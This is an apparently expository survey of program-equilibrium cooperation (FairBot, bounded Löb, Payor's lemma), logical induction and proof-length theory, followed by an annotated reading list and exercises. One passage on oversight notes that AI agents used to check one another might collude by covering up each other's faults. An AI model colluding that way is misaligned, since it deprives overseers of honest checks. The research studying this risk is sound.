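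The workshop version uses its own special-purpose calculus, so its outcomes are not directly about searches through PA proofs. The November version is based on PA, but its proofs are trees in which each node is a set of formulas written out in full. Proofs may therefore be longer than in a system that lists one formula per line, which could change the thresholds.

For this calculus, Duclaux and colleagues prove that the work needed to verify a proof of length *a* (in symbols) grows at most like *a*¹⁶. Any polynomial bound is enough for the bounded Löb theorem, but even with all constants set to 1, *k* overtakes (lg *k*)¹⁶ only at about 3.5 × 10³². The actual thresholds may be much lower, since *a*¹⁶ is only an upper bound.

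Duclaux and colleagues also calculated equilibria for a library of eight programs. Each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Players may choose programs at random. The equilibria fall into three groups, in which the probability of mutual cooperation is 1, 11/18 and 0.

In one of the fully cooperative equilibria, each player picks CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and FairBot with probability 1/3. A player who switched to DefectBot would earn 3 points two thirds of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2, the same as cooperating. If the other player picked FairBot any less often, switching would raise the average. FairBot is the only program that both players use in every fully cooperative equilibrium of this library, always with a probability of at least 1/9.

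They then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. When they added two programs that each defect against one particular opponent, the share ending in full cooperation fell to 97.5%. One of these programs defects against FairBot but cooperates with DefectBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and a different library of programs could give different results.

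### The cost of searching

For simplicity, Critch and colleagues let their programs try all texts in alphabetical order. They acknowledge the objection that this exponential search could make the programs useless in practice. They reply that two FairBots could try the known proof of their own cooperation first and finish in a tiny fraction of a second. They also conjecture that a FairBot with a more flexible search could run on an ordinary computer. The more the opponent's code may vary, the longer the search is likely to take.

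Trying likely proofs first helps only when a proof exists. There is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot_k must check every text of at most k symbols before it defects. A practical version would have to give up after a fixed time, or stop once it had proved that its opponent defects.

The Lean pipeline is some evidence that software can find arguments of this kind. But the pipeline proves in Lean what the programs would do, whereas a working FairBot would have to find a proof in its own system during the game.

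### Simulating the opponent

Another approach is to run the opponent's program. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed the ε-grounded FairBot, which *A failed solution to open-source game theory* writes out in a few lines of code. The bot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two copies meet, each simulation may start another, but each level has probability ε of being the last. The innermost program cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players cooperate. With ε = 0.01, a chain contains 100 runs on average and exceeds 500 about 0.7% of the time. Against DefectBot, the program cooperates 1% of the time. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player who switches to DefectBot earns 1.02 points on average instead of 2, so cooperation is still an equilibrium.

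This method needs no proof system and has no unknown threshold. Levine notes that its proponents consider it more robust than Löb's argument and "less mind-bending". But with three players, each program must simulate two others, so the number of simulations can double at every level and the process may never end. In 2025 Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised the method to more players and a wider range of equilibria. Their strongest results assume that the programs share a source of random numbers, which lets all the simulations stop at the same level.

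In 2022 Oesterheld showed that his ε-grounded program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. If FairBot_k finds a proof that both are certain to cooperate, it cooperates, and so does the ε-grounded program, whether it acts immediately or copies FairBot. A short proof of mutual cooperation would therefore make both programs cooperate, and by the bounded Löb theorem such a proof exists for large k. But simulating FairBot includes running its proof search, so the combination can be as slow as the search.

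### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a way to prove cooperation without the self-referential sentence in Löb's argument. Let x be the sentence "every program in the group cooperates". Each program cooperates if it finds a proof of □x → x. His lemma states that if PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

1. PA ⊢ x → (□x → x), because this is a tautology.
2. D1 and D2, applied to step 1, give PA ⊢ □x → □(□x → x).
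3. With the assumption, this gives PA ⊢ □x → x.
4. D1 gives PA ⊢ □(□x → x).
5. With the assumption again, PA ⊢ x.

The assumption follows from the programs' code, because a proof of □x → x makes every member cooperate. The proof uses neither the diagonal lemma nor D3. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* gives other designs for groups. In one, the members agree on a trusted process that activates only after verifying that doing so will lead them all to cooperate.

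*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* includes an argument that a related two-player program is never exploited. Program A cooperates if it proves "if A provably cooperates, then B cooperates". If A cooperates, PA can verify this by running A's code, and then verify that A provably cooperates. From this and the conditional A proved, PA proves that B cooperates, and so B does.

A bounded version of the lemma needs two limits on proof length. Suppose each program cooperates if it finds a proof of □_j x → x that is at most k symbols long. Step 2 turns a j-symbol proof of x into a slightly longer proof of this implication, so k must be slightly greater than j. The rest of the argument then works for large k, and the programs cooperate.

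But these limits leave the programs open to exploitation. If one player is DefectBot, then x is false, so □_j x → x amounts to the claim that x has no proof of at most j symbols. This follows from PA's consistency up to about j symbols. If that finite consistency statement has a short enough proof, the other program proves the implication and cooperates with DefectBot. The known bounds do not rule this out when k is slightly greater than j, and it must happen when k is a large enough power of j, because Pudlák showed that these consistency statements have proofs of length polynomial in j.

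If j is much greater than k, the danger disappears, because a proof of reflection that is much shorter than the proofs it covers yields a proof of x. The calculation is the same one that connects Löb's theorem with Friedman's bound. But then step 2 no longer fits within k, and showing that the programs cooperate requires the bounded Löb theorem after all.

### Opponents that are only partly visible

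All these programs read their opponent's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only a probability for each program they might face. Each cooperates if the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with add up to at least α. For α = 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome when the available information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. For α = 1, cooperation required complete transparency.

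They have AI oversight in mind. If developers use AI agents to check one another, the agents may cooperate by covering up each other's faults. Limiting what the agents know about each other might make collusion harder, although the evidence for this comes from eight very simple programs.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games (2025)* studies language models in games where players submit programs that read each other's code. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A language model that reads code without proving what it will do can misjudge it, so the model lacks FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

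Cooperating may still be worth the risk. Suppose the opponent reliably detects what we will do, matches our choice with probability q, and otherwise defects whatever we do. Cooperating earns 3q points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better whenever q is greater than 1/3.

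## From 2016: logical induction and its computational assumptions

FairBot_k relies on proofs, but Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence about what that program will do before any proof is available. Mathematicians are in the same position with a conjecture that has plenty of evidence but no proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for such degrees of confidence and an algorithm that meets it. Its main theorems hold however long the proofs of the sentences are, but they give no guarantee for any particular day of the algorithm's run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

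### Probabilities for unproved sentences

Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. If A implies B, its laws require B to be at least as probable as A. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of φ. To obey the laws exactly, a reasoner would have to know every logical consequence of what it knows.

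A traditional argument for these laws uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a rational person's betting odds must not allow one. But a bookmaker can make a sure profit just by knowing a logical fact that the other person doesn't. Someone who has calculated that the digit is 7 can buy a bet on φ for 10 cents and collect a dollar. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 called for a weaker requirement that a limited reasoner could meet. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the requirement by limiting the bookmaker's computing time.

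### Prices, traders and exploitation

In logical induction, a *deductive process* outputs a finite set Dₙ of theorems on each day n, and each set contains all the earlier ones. The examples below use the standard process, in which Dₙ is the set of sentences with a PA proof of at most n symbols.

On each day n, a *market* gives every sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ), a rational number between 0 and 1. A share of φ costs Pₙ(φ) dollars and is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. We can read a price of 75 cents as a probability of 75%.

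A *trader* is a program that outputs a trading strategy each day. The strategy lists some sentences, with a formula for how many shares of each to buy or sell. The formulas may use all prices up to and including that day's, but they must be continuous, so that a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in the order. For example, a strategy can compare the prices of φ and ¬¬φ. If φ is three cents cheaper, the trader buys 0.03 shares of φ and sells 0.03 shares of ¬¬φ, without having to estimate whether φ is true.

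Garrabrant and colleagues value shares in unsettled sentences by considering all the worlds that are still plausible. A plausible world on day n assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything in Dₙ true. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

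**Logical induction criterion.** No trader that runs in polynomial time exploits the market.

A market that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor. A trader can exploit a market without holding a share in a provable sentence. Suppose PA proves φ ∨ ψ but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process outputs φ ∨ ψ, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

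### A trader that profits from a pattern

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and let φₙ be the sentence that it does so on input n. PA can prove each φₙ, with a proof that traces the program's run on input n, even if it cannot prove the general statement. Suppose the shortest proof of φₙ has 2ⁿ symbols, so that φₙ appears on the list on day 2ⁿ, and the market prices each φₙ at 60 cents on day n. A trader buys one share of φₙ on day n, waits for φₙ to appear on the list, and then buys a share of that day's sentence.

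| Day of purchase | Sentence | Day of proof | Profit after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | φ₁ | 2 | $0.40 |
| 2 | φ₂ | 4 | $0.80 |
| 4 | φ₄ | 16 | $1.20 |
| 16 | φ₁₆ | 65,536 | $1.60 |
| 65,536 | φ₆₅₅₃₆ | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | $2.00 |

The trader never risks more than 60 cents, and its profit eventually passes any limit, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep pricing φₙ at 60 cents. But after day 1 the trader buys only on days given by the tower function, so its profits soon become extremely rare. A cleverer trader could earn money sooner, but the definition of exploitation does not limit how long the profits take.

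The published proof deals with two details that this sketch leaves out. First, the trader may not have time to work out what the deductive process has published, so on day n it runs the process for only about n steps and treats a share as unsettled until such a run confirms the result. Second, "buy if the price is below 90 cents" is a discontinuous rule, so the proof's trader buys a fraction of a share, which grows as the price falls below the threshold.

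### Where the time limits apply

| Part of the framework | Limit |
|---|---|
| A trader's strategy for day n | polynomial time in n |
| Writing down φₙ, the n-th sentence of a pattern | polynomial time in n |
| The deductive process | computable, at any speed |
| The market's prices | computable, with no time limit |
| The wait until prices are accurate | no computable limit |

Here "polynomial" means polynomial in n itself, whereas in bounded arithmetic it means polynomial in the number of digits of n. On day one million, a trader with time n² has a trillion steps, but it would have only about 400 if its time were the square of the number of binary digits of n.

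A logical inductor over PA can't be as fast as its traders, as a self-referential sentence shows.

1. For each n, the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence χₙ that is true exactly when Pₙ(χₙ) is below 0.5.
2. Suppose some program computes Pₙ(χₙ) in polynomial time. A trader can run this program before writing its strategy, so it knows whether χₙ is true.
3. If the price is below 50 cents, χₙ is true and the trader buys a share. Otherwise χₙ is false and the trader sells one. Either way it gains at least 50 cents.
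4. Its order is simply "buy one" or "sell one", a fixed number that doesn't depend on the price formula, so it satisfies the continuity condition.
5. By waiting until each sentence is settled before trading again, the trader limits its risk and exploits the market.

The same argument shows why the traders need a time limit. If every computable trader could take part, then for any computable market, some trader could calculate the prices in advance, so no computable market would meet the criterion.

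The construction works for any class of traders that a program can list. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial-time traders because they make the theorems easier to state and prove. If a program can list the sentences φₙ in polynomial time, it can also list φ₂ₙ, or the sentences whose numbers are squares. A theorem about the n-th sentence on the n-th day therefore also covers two sentences a day, or the n²-th sentence on day n. Traders limited to n² steps on day n would find fewer patterns, but the market would take less time to compute. Exponential-time traders would find more, but the market would take even longer to compute.

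### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm combines all polynomial-time traders into one and then chooses prices at which the combined trader cannot make much money.

1. **List the traders.** Go through all pairs of a program and a polynomial. Run the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows, and if it produces no valid strategy in that time, count this as no trade. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere in the list. Trader number k starts on day k.
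2. **Limit their budgets.** For each whole number b, make a copy of each trader that can never lose more than b dollars in a plausible world. Where necessary, the copy scales its trades down or stops trading.
3. **Combine them.** Multiply the trades of the copy of trader k with budget b by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, and add up all the copies.
4. **Set the prices.** Search for prices at which the combined trader's orders for day n earn at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world.

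Suitable prices exist by L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that any continuous map from a cube to itself leaves some point fixed. Each point of the cube is a list of prices. The map raises the price of any sentence that the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of any that it would sell, keeping every price in the range from 0 to 1. At a fixed point, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. The exact prices may be irrational, but rational prices close enough to them satisfy step 4.

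The combined trader earns less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar in total. If trader k exploited the market with a budget of b dollars, the combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of trader k's unlimited profits, while all the other copies together could lose at most $2. The combined trader's profits would then also be unlimited, which is impossible.

This calculation also gives a limit on what a single trader can earn. The copy of trader k with budget b makes less than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. The trader in the table needs a budget of only $1, so if it were number 20 in the list, it would earn less than about $6.3 million and could make at most about 16 million purchases at 60 cents. But it makes these purchases on tower-function days, so the limit would still allow the wrong price to last until roughly the day given by the tower function at 16 million.

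Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for the algorithm, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers. Two calculations give an idea of how much computation it needs. If the list orders programs by length, a typical 1,000-bit program starts trading around day 10³⁰⁰. When the algorithm searches for prices, 100 sentences priced in whole cents allow about 10²⁰⁰ price lists, and it may have to check 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of true and false for each list.

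### Theorems with long proofs

**Timely belief.** If a program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on in polynomial time, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1.

For example, after some day, the price of φₙ on day n is always above 99 cents. This holds however long the proofs are, though their length may affect how soon that day comes. The price of φₙ also stays high after day n, while the deductive process has yet to prove it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting new ones.

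A false sentence can have a high price for a while, because prices are forecasts. Some questions also have no pattern that an efficient trader could find. Let A(n) be a function that grows so fast that nobody can calculate the A(n)-th digit of π by day n. PA can eventually prove or disprove that this digit is a 7. If no efficient method predicts these digits better than chance, the price on day n of the sentence "the A(n)-th digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. The price of each such sentence later moves to $0 or $1.

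**Belief in finite consistency.** For every computable function f, the price of Con_PA(f(n)) on day n approaches 1.

This follows from timely belief. The sentences are quick to write because they can define f(n) with a short formula, as the googolplex sentence does. PA proves each of them by finite search, but if f is the tower function, the lower bounds of Friedman and Pudlák show that the proofs soon become far too long to write out. The market's price still approaches 1, because no trader has to produce the proofs.

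The theorem also holds for the finite consistency of any other consistent theory with a computable list of axioms, including ZFC and PA plus "PA is consistent". It does not depend on Pudlák's conjecture about whether PA has short proofs of such statements.

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that these results are unimpressive by themselves, because a program could get them by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. But a logical inductor also detects inconsistency early. If a program lists inconsistent theories in polynomial time, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "the n-th theory is consistent" approaches 0, even when the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

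PA neither proves nor refutes the unlimited consistency statement ¬□⊥, and the statement's price settles strictly between 0 and 1. The price cannot fall to 0 because a trader could buy one share when it drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on, spending at most $1 in total. If the price fell to 0, the trader would end up with unlimited shares, each worth $1 in some plausible world, and would exploit the market. A similar trader who sells shares prevents the price from rising to 1.

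One might want a reasoner to become certain of "every number has property φ" after seeing φ hold for more and more numbers. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, no computable method can always do this and also reach logically consistent beliefs in the limit. So the gap between finite and unlimited consistency is not peculiar to their algorithm.

### Trust in later prices

The market's future prices are the results of computations, so the market also has prices for sentences about them. From today's prices for those sentences, we can calculate the expected price of φ on a later day, such as day 2ⁿ. For a sequence of sentences that a program lists in polynomial time, the difference between today's price and the expected later price approaches 0.

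A stronger theorem is that, for large n, learning that φ will later cost more than 95 cents would justify a price of at least about 95 cents today, even if φ's current price is low. This resembles reflection, with "φ will have a high price" in place of "φ is provable". Löb's theorem makes reflection useless for unproved sentences in PA, so one might expect a similar problem here.

Suppose we replace "is provable" in Löb's argument with "costs at least 80 cents on day n", and use the false sentence ⊥ as the conclusion. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence λₙ equivalent to "if λₙ costs at least 80 cents on day n, then ⊥", so λₙ is true exactly when it costs less than 80 cents that day. In Löb's proof, PA proves the self-referential sentence and then proves that it is provable. In the market, traders would sell λₙ if its price were well above 80 cents, because it would then be false, and buy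 it if its price were well below, because it would then be true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can reliably predict whether it will be just above or just below.

The derivability condition D2, which Löb's proof uses twice, also fails when "provable" is replaced with "has a high price". If φ and φ → ψ are provable, so is ψ. But if they each have a price of 90 cents, even perfectly consistent probabilities guarantee a price of only 80 cents for ψ.

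Self-trust has an exception for sentences like λₙ. If we learn that λₙ will cost at least 80 cents on day n, we know it is false, so we should not price it at 80 cents. The theorem handles this by replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual one, so that a price barely over the threshold counts only slightly. A sentence whose price stays close to the threshold then causes no contradiction.

Löb's theorem still applies if we require certainty. A sentence's price approaches 1 only if PA proves the sentence. So the price of □φ → φ approaches 1 only if PA proves this implication, in which case PA also proves φ by Löb's theorem. For every other φ, the price of this reflection principle may become high, but its limit is below 1. An agent that required proof before approving a successor would still face the Löbian obstacle.

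### What a limit guarantees

All these guarantees concern the long run. If we change a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, it is still a logical inductor, so we could set every price to 0 on day 23 and the guarantees would still hold. On day 17 the market might price φ ∧ ψ at 12 cents and ψ at one cent, although φ ∧ ψ implies ψ, so someone who has to make a decision that day cannot rely on the guarantees.

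The logical induction criterion requires prices not only to be correct eventually, but also to reflect efficiently detectable patterns before the proofs arrive. The second requirement adds a lot. A program that prices every sentence at 0 until someone proves it, and at 1 from then on, eventually prices every theorem correctly but never anticipates a proof. Prices can even satisfy all the laws of probability in the limit without providing useful forecasts. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses Solomon Feferman's observation that PA can define a complete, consistent extension of itself. Giving the sentences in this extension probability 1 and all others 0 satisfies the laws, and a program can approximate these values in the limit.

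Nobody can calculate in general how long accurate prices will take. Suppose a computable function gave, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. For any sentence φ, we could then run two searches at once:

- Look for a proof of φ.
- Look for a margin, and a day after the one the function gives for it, on which the price of φ is further from 1 than the margin.

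If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If φ is not a theorem, its price converges to a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds. We could therefore decide whether any given sentence is provable, which Church showed is impossible.

Useful bounds may still be possible for restricted kinds of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between running time and speed of convergence, but leave it as an open problem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists two related gaps in the theory, which gives no upper bounds on what a limited reasoner can do and no usable estimates of how much computation the reasoner needs for a given task.

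Garrabrant and colleagues agree that their algorithm is impractical. They compare it with Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out but which shares its basic idea with practical methods that combine many predictors and give more weight to the accurate ones. To make their own method practical, they suggest choosing a narrow subject and very fast traders, and using standard approximation methods to find nearly stable prices. They had not tested this. Their algorithm also has no way to choose which computations to run next, so it cannot focus on a single question such as Goldbach's conjecture.

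In *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016), Critch asked for a procedure for managing beliefs and decisions with exactly 1 GB of memory, a 1 GHz processor and 1 TB of disk space. The procedure has to come with theorems about its performance, and finding it must not require a bigger computer than running it. Logical induction doesn't meet this standard, since its traders get more time every day and there is no fixed limit on the memory or time needed to compute its prices.

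### Decisions and finite tests

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to agents that face decision problems without knowing all the relevant mathematical facts. These agents choose between hypotheses that promise rewards. Roughly, an agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the high rewards they promise.

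For example, suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between 20 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some distant digit of π is a 7. A hypothesis that promises an average of 60 cents per ticket breaks its promise if the tickets pay only 10 cents on average. The agent should then take the 20 cents, except when it is testing a hypothesis. It can do this without calculating the digits in advance.

Oesterheld and colleagues also study games between such agents, where each agent's environment contains others that try to predict it. They prove a folk theorem, a game-theoretic result about which outcomes repeated play can sustain. Their approach covers how agents choose actions, which logical induction leaves out. But requiring an agent to test every hypothesis infinitely often still gives no guarantee for a fixed number of decisions.

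*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) uses a finite set of sentences with known logical relations instead of an infinite sequence of days. It measures how far a language model's probabilities for those sentences can be exploited. A trader may buy or sell at most one share in total, divided among the sentences in any way. The measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee in every world consistent with the logical relations.

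If a model assigns a probability of 60% to each of φ and ¬φ, a trader can sell half a share of each. The trader receives 60 cents and pays out 50 cents whichever sentence is true, for a profit of 10 cents. If the model gives 70% to a question in one wording and 50% in another, the trader can make the same profit by selling half a share at the higher price and buying half a share at the lower.

This test gives a result for one model at one time. It can still require a lot of computation, since 100 independent sentences allow 2¹⁰⁰ worlds. The paper also defines versions with restricted classes of traders. The test can only detect violations of the logical relations supplied to it, so a model that assigns a probability of 1% to a theorem with a long proof may pass if the test's inputs don't identify the sentence as a theorem. A logical inductor must eventually assign correct probabilities to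 such theorems if a program can list them efficiently, but nobody can calculate when.

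## What to read, and in what order

Logicians and complexity theorists wrote most of the works below for one another, so the reading order matters. A reader with one course in logic could check the bounded Löb proof in about five weeks. Reaching current research in proof complexity would probably take a year or more.

### Preparation

The logic course has to cover both incompleteness theorems, as Herbert Enderton's *A Mathematical Introduction to Logic* (second edition, 2001), a standard textbook, does. Critch's proof constantly uses the fact that PA has a formula describing the graph of each computable function, for which he cites the second part of René Cori and Daniel Lascar's *Mathematical Logic* (2001). Peter Smith's *An Introduction to Gödel's Theorems* moves more slowly and is free online. A good test of readiness is to write out the ten steps of Löb's proof from memory, with the derivability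 condition that each step uses.

The reading requires less complexity theory. The first two chapters of Sanjeev Arora and Boaz Barak's *Computational Complexity* (2009) cover polynomial time, NP and reductions, and readers taking the long route also need the chapter on circuits. Chen and Mutreja's *Logic, Peano Arithmetic, and Bounded Arithmetic* (2025), a free set of notes on a lecture by Toniann Pitassi at Columbia, is a refresher on the logic that starts with the definition of a formal language.

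### Lengths of proofs

The main text is Pudlák's 1998 handbook chapter, *The Lengths of Proofs*, which is free on the website of the Czech Academy of Sciences. It has about 80 pages before the references, but a reader interested in bounded agents needs less than a third of those pages.

- Section 2 sets out a standard calculus and the ways to measure a proof. One measure corresponds to a computer's memory. It is the size of the smallest blackboard on which someone could present the proof, wiping off each lemma after its last use.
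- Section 3, on short formulas, is nine pages long and contains the technique behind partial truth definitions. It should not be skipped.
- Section 4 compares lines with symbols and trees with sequences, and discusses Kreisel's conjecture. Section 5 gives the cost of eliminating the cut rule. Both can wait.
- Section 6 proves the bounds on finite consistency in eight pages. These are the pages closest to the bounded Löb theorem.
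- Section 7 surveys speedup theorems.
- Sections 8 to 10 concern propositional proofs and their connection with bounded arithmetic. They belong to the long route.

The chapter predates work by Hrubeš and by Freund and Pakhomov on stronger theories with short consistency proofs. Pudlák's later survey, *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, is the natural next read after section 6 and sets out his conjectures.

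Buss's 2021 lecture slides take about an hour to read and are a good introduction to section 6, because they prove Friedman's lower bound in five lines. They leave out most other proofs. Buss's 1994 paper, also free, proves Gödel's 1936 claim for proof length measured in lines. It is much harder, and uses higher-order arithmetic and the theorem on polynomial equations that Matiyasevich completed. Its second proof, loosely based on a method of Richard Statman's, is worth reading for anyone who suspects that speedup is only a trick of self-reference.

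A companion paper from 1995 proves the lower bound in Gödel's letter to von Neumann. The hard part is describing a run of n steps with only about n symbols, since recording the whole tape at every step would take about n². Buss's slides outline the solution, which is to divide the tape into blocks of about log n symbols and record the machine's state only at intervals.

### Bounded arithmetic

The easiest place to start is Li's free notes on Cook's theory PV, which assume some computer science but little proof theory. Chapter 1 explains polynomial-time reasoning informally, chapter 2 defines PV, and chapter 5 translates PV proofs into propositional logic. Chapters 3 and 4 build up logic, lists and a small programming language inside PV in great detail, and most readers can skim them at first.

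The detail is there because researchers often say that a proof is "in" some weak theory and then write it in ordinary prose. Li considers this dangerous now that cryptography papers combine such proofs with exact theorems about the same theory. If a step turns out to need a slightly stronger theory, those theorems may no longer apply.

Li's notes leave out theories with quantifiers, arguments with nonstandard models, and complexity classes smaller than polynomial time. They work with binary strings, so a reader who moves on to S¹₂ has to switch back to numbers.

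Buss's work fills the first of these gaps. His *Introduction to Bounded Arithmetic I* (2016) and his 2019 slides give an overview. He also wrote the first two chapters of the handbook that contains Pudlák's chapter. The first covers cut elimination, which is needed to prove the witnessing theorem, and the second places bounded arithmetic among the other fragments of PA. After these, his 1986 book *Bounded Arithmetic*, originally his thesis, is best for the full details of the witnessing theorem and of incompleteness in S¹₂, but it predates nearly all the results on what these theories cannot prove about circuits.

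Four other books are more useful for reference than for reading from cover to cover:

- Petr Hájek and Pudlák's *Metamathematics of First-Order Arithmetic* (1993) is the place to look up cuts, interpretations and fragments of PA. Bounded arithmetic is in the last chapter.
- Krajíček's *Bounded Arithmetic, Propositional Logic, and Complexity Theory* (1995) has chapters on definable computations (6), witnessing theorems (7), translations into propositional logic (9) and optimal proof systems (14). Its chapters on lower bounds for propositional proofs are the most dated.
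- Krajíček's *Proof Complexity* (2019) is the better book for propositional proofs, including those lower bounds.
- Stephen Cook and Phuong Nguyen's *Logical Foundations of Proof Complexity* (2010) is the most systematic on small complexity classes. Its theories have separate variables for numbers and for strings of bits, so their notation differs from Buss's.

The best survey of recent results is Oliveira's *Meta-Mathematics of Computational Complexity Theory* (2025). It focuses on which complexity bounds the theories of bounded arithmetic can and cannot prove, and also covers the techniques and open problems. Li also recommends an earlier version. The survey dates from April 2025, so it lacks the 2026 work on randomised reasoning and on algebraic circuits. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* is a more current starting point for algebraic circuits.

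### Bounded agents and logical induction

Section 2 of Levine's survey is the easiest account of FairBot. It is a few pages long, explains the difference between PA ⊢ φ and □φ, and assumes no knowledge of AI safety. The 2014 paper by Barasz and colleagues comes next. It uses the provability logic GL and its Kripke models, but no facts about proof length.

Critch's 2016 preprint uses the diagonal lemma with a free variable and the derivability conditions with lengths attached. The proof, in sections 3 to 5, is only a few pages long. The theorem's hypothesis needs Critch's correction of July 2026, and the preprint does not prove for any particular system that verifying a proof takes few enough steps.

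Appendices B and C of the paper by Duclaux and colleagues supply that missing proof for one calculus without using Critch's abbreviations. However, they often show that a proof exists by checking that a sentence holds in every model and then applying Gödel's completeness theorem. That theorem doesn't give the proof's length, so the appendices contain no explicit thresholds. Readers of the 2022 paper by Critch, Dennis and Russell also need Appendix B, because it corrects the example about DIMCID and updates several of the open problems.

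A reader can take up the paper on logical induction straight after the preparatory course, without any of this work on proof length. The paper uses the diagonal lemma, the representation of computable functions in PA, polynomial time and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It makes sense to read the definition of the criterion and the list of properties first, then one or two of the proofs about traders, which make the construction of the algorithm easier to follow.

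### Versions checked by computer

The largest collection of relevant formal proofs is *Foundation*, a Lean library by Shogo Saitou and Mashu Noguchi. It contains the completeness theorem, cut elimination, both incompleteness theorems and Löb's theorem. Solovay's theorem about GL is in a companion library, FormalizedFormalLogic's *ProvabilityLogic*.

The paper by Saitou and Noguchi is a good guide to both libraries and to earlier efforts, which began with Natarajan Shankar in 1986. Russell O'Connor's version took a shortcut by assuming several facts that the second incompleteness theorem needs, and Lawrence Paulson's did so by using finite sets instead of numbers. Saitou and Noguchi work in arithmetic throughout, but their proof of the second theorem covers only theories at least as strong as IΣ₁, which excludes S¹₂. *An Abstract Formalization of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Popescu and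 Traytel, 2026) uses the proof assistant Isabelle to prove the theorems for any logic that meets a list of conditions, so it is easy to see which assumption each variant uses.

Duclaux and colleagues' library on bounded proofs has about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Nobody has to read them all, because every result rests on ten definitions, which `Tour.lean` collects and explains. The bounded Löb theorem is named `family_found`. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* is less useful for bounded proofs because its calculus is not PA.

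Much less of bounded arithmetic has been formalized. *Formalization of bounded arithmetic*, a Master's project at the University of Warsaw, aims to formalize Cook and Nguyen's book in Lean and eventually to extract programs from its proofs. It still lacks many basic lemmas, and Lean takes so long to simplify the induction axioms that some of its proof-search tools time out. The project's page links to a free PDF of the book.

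### Three exercises

**1. Define a large number with a short formula.** Let φ₀(x, y) be y = Sx, and let φₙ₊₁(x, y) be ∃z(φₙ(x, z) ∧ φₙ(z, y)). Show that φₙ expresses y = x + 2ⁿ. Written out, φ₂₀ contains φ₀ 1,048,576 times. Now show that this definition of φₙ₊₁ is equivalent to the first, although it mentions φₙ only once:

∃z ∀u ∀v (((u = x ∧ v = z) ∨ (u = z ∧ v = y)) → φₙ(u, v))

Each level now adds a few dozen symbols, and φ₂₀ contains φ₀ only once. Pudlák uses this technique in section 3 and credits it to Jeanne Ferrante and Charles Rackoff. Doing this exercise makes it much easier to believe that a truth definition for formulas of depth 100 can be short.

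**2. The exponent in Friedman's lower bound.** Buss's version uses a sentence which expresses that it has no proof of at most n^δ symbols, for some δ below 1. If verifying a proof of m symbols takes m³ symbols, which values of δ does the argument allow, and what lower bound does it give for n = 10¹²?

The verification takes n^(3δ) symbols and must fit within n, so δ must be less than 1/3. With δ = 0.3, a proof of Con_PA(10¹²) needs at least about 4,000 symbols, ignoring constant factors. If verifying a proof of m symbols takes only m^1.1 symbols, δ can be 0.9 and the bound rises to about 63 billion. The exercise shows that the strength of the bound depends almost entirely on how efficiently the theory can check its own proofs.

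**3. The best way to check whether you understand the bounded Löb proof is to write a length beside every line.** You can take f(k) = k and use letters for the lengths that do not depend on k.

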